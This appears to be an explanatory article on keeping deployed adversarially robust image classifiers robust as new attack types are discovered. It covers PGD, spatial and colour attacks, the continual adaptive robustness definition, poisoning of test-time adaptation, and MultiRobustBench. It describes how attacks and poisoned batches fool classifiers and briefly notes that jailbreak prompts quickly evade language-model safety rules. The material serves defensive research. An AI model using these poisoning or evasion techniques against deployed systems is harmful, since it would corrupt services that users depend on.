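# Adapting deployed robust image classifiers to newly discovered attack types

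## Why a robust image classifier fails against a new kind of attack

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial examples are images deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them, though a person would still give them the original label. They matter wherever someone gains from a wrong label, as in face authentication or content moderation. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. This works reasonably well against the kind of alteration used in training, but it often does very little against other kinds, and researchers keep finding new ones.

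*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to resist l2 attacks, which change pixel values by a small total amount. The training data was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 69.7% of the test images under l2 attack, but only 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly out of place. A defender who has deployed such a model can train a new one from scratch or adapt the old one, but adapting it can damage its existing robustness.

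### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Most later work uses the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss under that change low, on average over the images.

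Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attackers and defenders both approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and no value may change by more than 8/255. PGD then works as follows.

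1. Start from a random point within 8/255 of the original image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, for instance 2/255.
4. Project. If a value has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
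5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times during training and more during testing.

Adversarial training runs this search on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the clean ones. Ten steps of PGD add ten forward and ten backward passes through the network to every update, which is why robust training is slow.

To test whether PGD searches well enough, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better. This conjecture is about the search within $S$, which in their experiments was the l-infinity ball described below. If the loss stays low for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed, but the formula does not constrain how the network responds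 to changes outside $S$.

### The main attack types

Three of the common attack types alter an image by adding to its pixel values, and they differ in how they limit the change. An l-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single value. An l2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares. An l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can change a few values by a large amount.

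The usual l-infinity and l2 limits each allow changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). Changing each by 8/255, the usual l-infinity limit, gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who stays within that l2 limit can change a single value by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what the l-infinity limit allows.

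Other attacks move the picture's content. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, which moves each pixel slightly and fills in the new image by interpolating between the four nearest original pixels. It penalises displacements that differ sharply between neighbours, so the image bends smoothly. Such movement can be hard to see but large in l2 distance, as when a whole photograph shifts by one pixel. Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on the displacement and gave the smoothness penalty a weight of 0.05, whereas later experiments use 0.05 as a bound on the displacement itself. The elastic attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) also warps the image, but it caps each displacement and then blurs the displacement field to make it smooth.

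*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColor, which applies one colour function to the entire image. If it turns one shade of red slightly pink, it does so everywhere that shade appears. Such uniform changes are harder to notice than scattered ones, so the attack can make larger changes. The JPEG attack converts small patches of the image into frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does, then runs PGD on the coefficients and converts them back into an image.

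Perceptual attacks are meant to cover every change a person would overlook. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measures the distance between two images with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which is the l2 distance between the normalised activations the images produce at several layers of a neural network. An attacker may make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance from the original image under a set limit.

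Attacks that use synthetic effects need not be invisible. The snow attack of Kang and colleagues scatters flake-like specks over the image and adjusts their intensity and direction to fool the classifier. Their Gabor attack overlays a noise texture and adjusts properties such as its orientation. Later experiments also use the Pixel, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope effects from a revised version of the same test suite.

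| Attack type | What the limit caps | Limits in published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Largest change to any value | 8/255 on CIFAR-10; 4/255 on ImageNet |
| l2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 on CIFAR-10; about 4.7 on ImageNet-100 |
| l1 | Sum of absolute changes | 612,000 on ImageNet-100, with values from 0 to 255 (a large setting) |
| StAdv | Pixel displacement | 0.05 |
| Elastic | Displacement before smoothing | Six sizes per evaluation |
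| ReColor | Shift along each axis of a rescaled colour space | 0.06 |
| JPEG | Largest change to a frequency coefficient | 0.125 on ImageNet-100 |
| LPIPS | Distance between network activations | 0.5 |
| Snow | Strength of the effect | 8 on ImageNet-100 (a large setting) |
| Gabor | Strength of the effect | 6.25 to 3,200 on ImageNet-100 |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The numbers in the last column can't be compared across rows, and settings that look equivalent do not produce equally visible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and altered images and asked whether the two differed. At medium settings, participants answered "different" for 11% of l-infinity pairs, 17% of StAdv pairs and 42% of ReColor pairs, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

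### Why robustness does not carry over

Robustness transfers better between some attack types than between others. Laidlaw and Feizi trained separate CIFAR-10 networks against ReColor, StAdv and an l-infinity attack, then tested every network against every attack. The StAdv-trained network had 26.2% accuracy under StAdv and 0.5% under the l-infinity attack. The l-infinity-trained network had 30.6% accuracy under its own attack, 16.0% under StAdv and 50.6% under ReColor, even higher than the 45.8% of the ReColor-trained network. Their explanation is that ReColor and l-infinity attacks both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves content between pixels.

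Training with an l2 limit large enough to cover the other attacks would give a poor classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the l2 and l-infinity lengths of adversarial examples from five attack types and found that they varied enormously from type to type, so a ball containing them all would have to be huge. They also compared which ImageNet-100 images are vulnerable to which attacks, and the images vulnerable to l2 changes overlapped only partly with those vulnerable to StAdv. An l2-trained model therefore has weaknesses that l2 training does not address.

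### A new attack type or a new procedure

A "new attack" can mean a new attack space or a new attack procedure, which Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Position*. An attack space is the set of altered images that an attacker may produce from a given original. It is defined by a type and a strength, such as all images within l2 distance 0.5 of the original. An attack procedure is an algorithm that searches this set for an image that fools the model.

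FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are different procedures that can search the same l-infinity ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted AutoAttack as the standard test for its public leaderboard of robust models. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the last (Square Attack) needs no gradients.

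Measured accuracy can depend greatly on the attack procedure, as shown by two that Laidlaw and colleagues built for the LPIPS space. Perceptual PGD follows the step-and-project recipe. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack instead subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective whenever the image exceeds the LPIPS limit, and raises the penalty until the result fits. On the same ImageNet-100 network, with the same limit of 0.5, accuracy was 29.2% under Perceptual PGD and 2.4% under the Lagrangian attack. Perceptual PGD therefore missed existing adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the test images.

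A new attack procedure exposes a weakness to perturbations the defender already meant to cover. The earlier accuracy figure was too high, and the remedy is a stronger search in testing and perhaps in training. A new attack type uses perturbations that lie at least partly outside that set, so a better search of the old set cannot find them all. An attack of the same type with a larger limit falls between these cases. The l-infinity ball of radius 12/255 contains the ball of radius 8/255, so the defender must cover new perturbations, but they border the old set. Dai and colleagues include such enlargements among the attacks a model must adapt to in their 2025 experiments.

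*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, also updates a model as attacks arrive in sequence, but Dai and colleagues point out that those attacks are different procedures for searching the same l-infinity space. Success against them is therefore weaker evidence that a model can adapt to an attack that bends the image or changes its colours.

### Clean, robust, average and union accuracy

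Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute that for a realistic network, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. As Croce and colleagues stress, this is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

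With several attacks there are two ways to combine the results. Average accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all of the attacks, so that one success for the attacker counts as failure. Take five images, all of them classified correctly when clean:

| Image | l2 | StAdv | ReColor | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
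| A | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| B | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| C | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| D | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| E | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Accuracy averages 67% across the attacks, but union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, is 20%. This is well below the accuracy under the worst single attack because the attacks cause errors on different images. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy, and the two are equal only when the most damaging attack causes errors on every image that the others do.

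Union accuracy usually matters most to a defender, since a real attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given image. But it means little unless the reader knows which attacks it covers. The CIFAR-10 model from the opening had a union accuracy of 69.7% when only the l2 attack was known. Across the four attacks that Dai and colleagues eventually ran on it (l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor), its average accuracy was 36.28% and its union accuracy was 1.24%.

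### Forgetting and replay

Fine-tuning a deployed model on a new attack is the obvious repair, but it can make the model less robust to the attacks it was originally trained on. The same problem occurs in continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks in turn and aims for it to perform as well as if it had learned them all together. Training on a later task changes weights that an earlier task depended on, so performance on the earlier task drops, sometimes drastically. Researchers call this forgetting. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their l2-trained model on StAdv alone, its accuracy under l2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.45%.

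Replay is the standard countermeasure to forgetting. The trainer mixes data from earlier tasks, or a substitute for it, into the training data for the new task, so that an update that harms performance on the earlier tasks also raises the training loss.

When a new attack appears, the training images, labels and classes stay the same, and only the set of permitted alterations grows. By contrast, a model that must learn to recognise a new class, such as zebras, needs new photographs and a new label, and it may no longer have access to the photographs of horses it trained on. Replay is easier with attacks because the defender can keep each old attack procedure and run it again on the ordinary training images. Stored adversarial examples would be stale, since adversarial training needs examples made against the current weights. Dai and colleagues therefore consider forgetting less of a limitation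 here than in continual learning generally, as the defender's list of known attacks only gets longer. Replay does take computing time, because each old attack requires its own search.

Some of the robustness lost after an update can come from a trade-off between attacks rather than from forgetting. Laidlaw and colleagues note that training on several attacks at once generally gives less robustness to each than training on that one alone. Replay cannot remove this trade-off. Separating it from forgetting requires a comparison model trained on all the attacks together. Whatever robustness that model also lacks is due to the trade-off, and only the remaining loss is forgetting.

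The advantage over ordinary continual learning also depends on knowing how each attack works. A defender who has only a few altered images, and not the procedure that made them, cannot generate new examples against the updated weights and can replay only those images when the next attack arrives.

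## What an update must achieve, and how quickly

A defender who updates a deployed model has to decide how much robustness is enough, against which attacks, and by when. Dai, Xiang and colleagues proposed a way to set that target in their 2024 position paper. They argued that research had concentrated on single attack types while attackers choose from a far larger range of changes, so the resulting defences may not be practical. They highlighted three problems. In simultaneous multiattack robustness, the defender knows all the attacks before training. In unforeseen attack robustness, the model faces attacks it was not trained on. In continual adaptive robustness (CAR), which the paper introduced, attacks are discovered one after another and the defender may change the model each time.

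### The error limits and the grace period

Dai and colleagues restated CAR in 2025. Each attack $P$ has a time $T(P)$ at which the defender discovers it, and the knowledge set at time $t$ holds every attack discovered so far:

$$K(t)=\{P : T(P)\le t\}$$

Attacks enter this set and never leave it. The measure of the deployed model $h_t$ is its union loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ \ell\big(h_t(P(x,y,h_t)),\,y\big)\right]$$

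Here $P(x,y,h_t)$ is the altered image that the attack produces from $x$ when run against the current model. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the union loss is one minus the union accuracy.

The defender then fixes a strict limit $\delta_{\text{known}}$, a looser limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ and a grace period $\Delta t$. A defence achieves CAR if, at every moment after deployment:

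- the union loss is at most $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ when any attack became known less than $\Delta t$ ago;
- the union loss is at most $\delta_{\text{known}}$ otherwise.

The looser limit applies as soon as the defender learns of an attack, before anyone has had time to update the model. The deployed model therefore needs some robustness to attacks it was not trained on. The l2-trained CIFAR-10 model from the previous section had 2.08% accuracy under StAdv, so it would have met the looser limit on the day StAdv appeared only if its owner tolerated an error of about 98%.

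During the grace period, the looser limit covers the whole knowledge set, including the old attacks. A defender may let robustness to earlier attacks drop, as long as it recovers before the period ends. Each discovery starts a new grace period, so if attacks arrive more often than once per $\Delta t$, the strict limit never applies.

Dai and colleagues give no numerical values for the limits or the grace period. Choosing them is hard because the limits stay fixed while the set of attacks grows, and adding an attack can never lower the union loss of a given model. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the best union accuracy on the known attacks was 69.84% with one attack, 55.83% with two, 36.66% with three and 36.02% with four. A strict limit of 50% error could have been met in the first two stages but not afterwards.

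Both limits are averages over images, so they do not protect any particular image. An update could keep union accuracy at 50% while failing on half of the images the old model got right and correcting as many others. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* calls these new errors negative flips. In malware detection, a negative flip can mean that a program the old model caught now passes as legitimate.

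### How an attack becomes known

A defender can learn of a new attack from a published paper, from an adversary who uses it, or from its own security team. A paper normally describes the procedure, so the defender can run it on the training images and start fine-tuning at once. Attackers can read the paper too, so the length of the grace period matters. A security team that finds an attack also has the procedure, and if no attacker has found it yet, the defender can finish the update before anyone exploits the weakness.

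A defender may not notice an adversary's new attack for months, and even then captures only the altered images. The defender can begin ordinary adversarial fine-tuning only after reconstructing the procedure that produced them. Otherwise, the defender needs methods that learn directly from the captured images.

Dai and colleagues (2025) mention research groups and security teams, but not adversaries, when they explain why the knowledge set grows. Their motivating example is a published spatial attack. Leaving out adversaries affects the definition.

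### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 definitions

The 2024 definition also covers attacks that only the attacker knows. In the 2025 version, the union loss covers only attacks in the defender's knowledge set, so an attack used in secret doesn't count until the defender discovers it. Despite its name, $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ then applies only to attacks the defender has recently learned about. The narrower version is easier to check because nobody can test a model against an attack they don't know about. Researchers can simulate the broader version by holding some attacks back, and Dai and colleagues report accuracy on attacks they have not yet introduced to the model.

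The 2024 definition also limits clean error, while the 2025 version does so only indirectly. An attacker can usually leave an image unchanged, so clean error can't exceed the union loss, but a strict limit of 50% on that loss would still permit a model that mislabels half of all ordinary images. Most operators would want a much tighter limit on clean error. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their l2-trained model on StAdv alone, its clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 80.89%, a drop that users would notice even without an attack.

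### Average, worst-case and composed attacks

The 2025 definition uses the worst known attack for each image. A defender could instead limit the average error across attacks, but a model can meet that target and still miss the 2025 one. With error limited to 50%, the model in the previous section's five-image example would pass on the average (67% accuracy) and fail on the union (20%). An average suits only a defender whose attackers each use the same attack on every image.

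A composed attack applies several changes to one image, such as bending it and then shifting its colours. A classifier that labels an image correctly after each change alone may get it wrong after both. In the five-image example, the classifier was right about only image A under all three attacks, and a composed attack might cause it to get that one wrong too. If every component can also leave the image unchanged, composed attacks include all the single ones, so accuracy under them can't be higher than union accuracy. The search is also larger, because four attacks, each used once, can be applied in 24 orders.

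### A worked timeline

Suppose a defender sets the strict limit at 50% error and the looser limit at 75%, with a grace period of seven days. Union accuracy must then be at least 25% during a grace period and at least 50% at all other times. These limits, and all dates and accuracies below, are invented.

| Day | Event | Known attacks | Union accuracy | Required | 2025 definition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
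| 1 | Model in service | l2 | 68% | 50% | Yes |
| 31 | A paper published on day 30 describes StAdv | l2, StAdv | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| 34 | Defender deploys an update | l2, StAdv | 54% | 25% | Yes |
| 37 | Grace period ends | l2, StAdv | 54% | 50% | Yes |
| 61 | Security team found ReColor on day 60 | l2, StAdv, ReColor | 33% | 25% | Yes |
| 65 | Defender deploys an update | l2, StAdv, ReColor | 46% | 25% | Yes |
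| 67 | Grace period ends | l2, StAdv, ReColor | 46% | 50% | No |
| 70 | Defender deploys a second update | l2, StAdv, ReColor | 51% | 50% | Yes |
| 91 | Defender identified an adversary's elastic attack on day 90 | l2, StAdv, ReColor, elastic | 18% | 25% | No |

On day 67 the update has improved the model, but not enough, and the defender is not back within the limit until three days later. The definition applies at every moment, so this lapse means the defence as a whole has not achieved CAR. Oddly, if another attack had been discovered on day 66, a new grace period would have begun and the shortfall would have been allowed, provided that union accuracy over all four attacks stayed above 25%.

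The failure on day 91 is different because no fine-tuning could have been ready by then. Only an initial model or earlier update that was more robust to unforeseen attacks would have helped.

Suppose the adversary had been using the elastic attack since day 75. The defender complies with the 2025 definition until day 90. The 2024 definition counts the secret attack from the start, so the failure begins on day 75 if the looser limit applies to that attack. Suppose also that the second ReColor update cut clean accuracy to 84% when the defender had promised 88%. The model would then break the clean limit from day 70, the same day it returned to compliance with the 2025 definition.

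### Retraining on everything and never updating

The grace period connects CAR to the two older problems. If $\Delta t$ were zero, the strict limit would apply to each attack as soon as it was discovered. The defender would need a model that already resists attacks it never trained on, which is the problem of unforeseen attack robustness. If $\Delta t$ were long enough, the defender could discard the model after every discovery and train a new one on all known attacks, which is the problem of simultaneous multiattack robustness.

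Dai and colleagues treat never updating and retraining from scratch as trivial solutions to CAR. Never updating takes no time, but existing defences against unforeseen attacks are not robust enough across many attack types, so the defender would have to accept a much looser $\delta_{\text{known}}$. Retraining from scratch needs a longer grace period. Two standard training objectives, the average and the maximum loss over all known attacks, require running every attack on every image, so each newly discovered attack makes the next retraining slower. The old model stays in service while the new one trains, so even a defender who always retrains depends on some robustness to unforeseen attacks. Fine-tuning aims for a $\delta_{\text{known}}$ nearly as strict as retraining allows, within a shorter grace period.

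Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, doubt that any reactive updates can keep up with new attacks. They distinguish robustness (stable performance under known disturbances), resilience (returning to the earlier state after a shock) and antifragility (improving because of the shock). In these terms, CAR mainly requires resilience. An antifragile version would require $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ to shrink over time, so that each update left the model better prepared for the next unforeseen attack.

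Jin and Lee argue that new vulnerabilities can appear faster than any patch cycle. They cite language models, where prompts that evade the safety rules often emerge within days of an update. Their formal argument that catastrophic failures are inevitable is less applicable to image classifiers, because it concerns decisions made over several steps. They state that no such failure arises in a single-step problem, and labelling one image is a single-step problem. Their point about pace still applies to CAR, because a defender who faces a new attack every few days could satisfy the definition while remaining under the looser limit indefinitely.

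### Adversarial resilience

CAR takes for granted that the defender can run each known attack. Adversarial resilience is the harder problem in which the defender sees only attacked images, without the formula or procedure behind them, and must still recover. (The word "resilience" is narrower here than in Jin and Lee's usage.)

Captured images arrive without correct labels. The deployed model can't label them reliably, because the attacker altered the images to make it misclassify them, and training on its labels would reinforce the mistakes. People can label the images by eye, but this uses up part of the grace period. The defender also has to work out which incoming images are attacks.

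An attacker who knows that the defender trains on captured images can submit some to corrupt the update. The best evidence comes from test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to incoming unlabelled images while in use. Many such models rescale their internal activations using the mean and variance of the current batch, so a few malicious images shift those statistics and change the predictions on everyone else's images. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. When malicious images made up 5% of a batch, the attack forced a chosen wrong label onto a chosen unaltered image more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. The attacker in that experiment knew the model's weights and could read other users' images.

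Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, considered those assumptions too generous. Their attacker knows only the original weights, sees only the answers to their own queries, and trains a stand-in model to imitate the deployed one. On CIFAR10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, their strongest attack on an adaptation method called TENT raised the error on other users' images from 19.72% to 73.86%. The same attack raised the error of another method, CoTTA, only from 16.46% to 17.54%. TENT trains on unfiltered input, whereas CoTTA averages its weights over time, so a single bad batch has less influence. The danger therefore depends heavily on how the defender updates. A defender who releases occasional updates can also inspect the images first, though a short grace period limits how carefully.

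Poisoned training data can also take effect one update later. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) altered the training data of one update so that a network would fail to learn from the next update, whose data were clean. They ran more than 4,480 simulations of six attacks, using two small image datasets and three continual-learning algorithms, and found all three algorithms vulnerable. Their networks were learning new classes, so the result may not fully apply to a classifier that learns new attacks. If it does, a poisoned update could meet both error limits on the day of release and still prevent the classifier from recovering from the next attack in time.

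The defender may also have very few attack images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* that earlier work on continual adversarial training often assumed plentiful attack data at every stage, which real defenders frequently lack. *Continual Adversarial Defense* had already included adapting from a few examples and adapting without catastrophic forgetting among its four design principles.

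Having few captured images makes an update hard to check as well as to train. If an updated model correctly labels 10 of 20 held-out captured images, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 27% to 73%. That range may be too optimistic, because the attacker made those images against the old weights and could run the attack procedure again on the new ones. Without that procedure, the defender can't compute the union loss, so can't tell whether the update has met either limit.

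## Measuring a model against many attack types

To estimate how much error a new attack will cause, a defender has to test the model on attacks it was not trained on. Until 2023, researchers studying multiple attacks each chose their own few types and strengths, which made their results hard to compare. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models under nine attack types at 20 strengths each. It was the largest comparison of its kind at the time, with 2,880 evaluations.

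### How MultiRobustBench tests a model

The nine attack types are l1, l2, l-infinity, StAdv, elastic, ReColor, LPIPS and two JPEG attacks. One JPEG attack limits the largest change to any frequency coefficient, and the other limits the sum of the changes. The attack strengths extend well beyond the usual training limits. The l2 strengths run from 0.125 to 2.5, five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and the l-infinity strengths go up to about 0.1, roughly three times the usual 8/255.

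Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest strength at which each attack type fools the model on a given image, because running 20 separate attacks of every type on every image would take a very long time. If an l2 change of 0.75 succeeds, they count that image as wrong at 0.75 and at every larger limit. To save more time, they run only two of AutoAttack's four components for the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. The tests still take so much computation that the benchmark covers only CIFAR-10.

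The benchmark accepts only models that always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and run no optimisation while classifying. Most of the attacks follow gradients, so a model with unusable gradients can look robust when the attack has failed to search properly. These requirements exclude defences that randomise their predictions or optimise each image before labelling it.

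Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks. An accuracy of 60% is poor under a very weak l2 attack but may be excellent under a strong elastic one. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each defended model with reference models trained on the attack being tested. For each attack, they averaged the robust accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks (fairly small networks with 18 layers) trained on that attack alone.

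### The competitiveness ratio

The competitiveness ratio (CR) is a model's robust accuracy as a percentage of the reference accuracy. Write $\text{acc}(h,P)$ for the accuracy of model $h$ under attack $P$, $\text{acc}^*(P)$ for the reference accuracy and $K$ for the set of attacks. The two leaderboards use the average and the minimum of the ratio:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right]$$

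$$\text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

All attacks count equally in the average, and $K$ includes unaltered images as a 181st "attack". With three invented attacks, the calculation looks like this:

| Attack | Model's accuracy | Reference accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 75 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 50 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 4 |

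The average ratio is 43 and the worst-case ratio is 4. A ratio can exceed 100 because ResNet-18 is only a stand-in for the best possible model, and a larger network may outperform it.

Dai and colleagues prefer ratios to union accuracy because one very strong attack can make union accuracy useless for comparing models. If even the best model does no better than chance under some attack, every model's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 will be below about 10%, however well the model handles the other attacks. Dividing by the reference accuracy corrects for this.

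The correction has a drawback for a defender working towards CAR, whose limits apply to union error. The worst-case ratio is the lowest ratio for any single attack over the whole test set, whereas union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. In the five-image example from the first section, the lowest accuracy under any one attack was 60%. With references of 80%, that gives a worst-case ratio of 75, yet union accuracy was 20%. A model can also have both a high ratio and a high error. If it reaches 90% of a 50% reference, it classifies only 45% of images correctly, which would break a strict limit of 50% error. The defender therefore needs the raw results for each image as well as the ratios.

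### The stability constant

A model trained on l2 changes up to 0.50 should not collapse when an attacker uses 0.51. The stability constant (SC) measures how sharply accuracy changes between a training attack and another attack of similar difficulty:

$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{\substack{P_1\in K_{\text{train}},\ P_2\in K\\ 0<|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le\alpha}}\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

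Here $K_{\text{train}}$ is the set of attacks the model trained on, and $s(P)$ is the difficulty of an attack, which the leaderboard measures as the reference model's error. Dai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 percentage points. Suppose the reference model's error is 40% under a training attack and 42% under an unfamiliar one, while the defended model's accuracy is 60% under the first and 20% under the second. Accuracy changes by 40 points for 2 points of extra difficulty, so the constant is 20, and a lower constant is better.

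The published constants run into the thousands, up to 5,823, which suggests that the measure is fragile. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so a constant that large requires two attacks whose reference errors differ by less than 0.02 points, which is fewer than two of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Near-ties between reference models seem to determine the result. That would also explain why Dai and colleagues found that changing $\alpha$ generally made no difference.

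The constant also depends on which attacks a model was trained on. One model, trained with random changes instead of adversarial examples, has a constant of only 1.75. Its $K_{\text{train}}$ contains only unaltered images, so the formula compares very few pairs. MultiRobustBench advises comparing constants only between models trained on the same attacks.

### What the 16 models showed

The models that do best on average are not the ones that do best in the worst case. These are the top three in each ranking:

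| Ranking | Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | l1, l2 and l-infinity, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | l2, with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | l1, l2 and l-infinity | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS, with variation regularization | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS (perceptual adversarial training) | 71.58% | 3.04 |
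| Worst case, 3rd | None (random changes only) | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The best average score is respectable, given that the model had trained on fewer than 9% of the attacks in the test. The runner-up had trained on fewer than 3% of them, all of the l2 type, and finished only 2.32 points behind. The worst-case scores are much lower. The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth, fifth and sixth by average score, and they have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16.

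The 3.30 is a percentage of the reference model's accuracy, but Dai and colleagues report it as 3.3% robustness in their 2024 position paper. The true accuracy must be lower. If the reference model reached 50% on that attack, for example, the defended model classified 1.65% of the images correctly. The conclusion that every model does worse than random guessing still holds, since a guess would be right 10% of the time. The score is the lowest across all 180 attacks, including strengths far above the usual training limits, so a defender who expects only weaker attacks could do better than it suggests.

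For a defender, most of these results are for unforeseen attacks. A model with a good average may stay within its looser limit against many of them, but none of the 16 models would do so against all of them under any limit an operator is likely to accept.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best average ratio across the elastic attacks was 38.48, achieved by an l-infinity model that ranked seventh in the average ranking. The best across the StAdv attacks was 50.35, achieved by the model trained with perceptual adversarial training, which ranked sixth.

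### Model size, training length and extra data

Because the 16 models differed in several ways, Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks, varying one factor at a time. They repeated the main comparisons with LPIPS, l-infinity and l2 training, and with training on l1, l2 and l-infinity together.

Larger networks generally did worse, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 scoring lower ratios than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, although earlier work had found that larger networks do better against a single known attack. With l-infinity training, ResNet-101 had much better clean accuracy than the smaller networks but lower ratios. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types they train on. Under LPIPS training, however, larger networks tended to have better worst-case ratios for StAdv and ReColor.

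Longer training generally raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case one. With l-infinity and l2 training, most of the drop happened within the first 50 passes through the training images. An untrained network guesses at random, so it gets about 10% right under any attack. As it learns to use features of the image, unfamiliar attacks can exploit those features. With LPIPS training, the elastic attack alone caused the drop. Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks to the training, but the curves barely changed.

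A million synthetic training images raised the average ratio under every kind of training. With LPIPS training, the average ratio reached 69.14, higher than any model on the leaderboard, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because these experiments used weaker searches for the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. The worst-case ratio hardly changed with LPIPS or l-infinity training, fell with l2 training, and rose when the network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together.

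For the LPIPS-trained networks, the extra images improved worst-case ratios for LPIPS, l1, l2, l-infinity and both JPEG attacks, but made them considerably worse for StAdv and ReColor. This breakdown matters because a defender who chose the initial model by its average score would have picked the one less prepared for a spatial or colour attack.

Dai and colleagues based MultiRobustBench on the idea that attackers would keep changing their methods. They planned to add new attacks as researchers published them, and hoped to include other image collections. In December 2025 the benchmark's site still used the same nine attack types and 20 strengths as in 2023, and covered only CIFAR-10.

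### ImageNet-UA: attacks kept out of training

ImageNet-UA tests robustness to unforeseen attacks on ImageNet photographs. In the original 2019 version, Kang and colleagues scored a model on each attack type by adding up its accuracies at six attack strengths and dividing by the sum of the accuracies of adversarially trained reference models. They then averaged these scores over six attack types.

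The 2019 method adds accuracies before dividing by the summed references, so it gives easy attacks more weight than the competitiveness ratio does. Suppose a model has accuracies of 80% and 2% at two attack strengths, against references of 90% and 20%. Its score under the 2019 method is 100 × 82/110, or about 75. Its average competitiveness ratio is about 49, because that average weights the two strengths equally.

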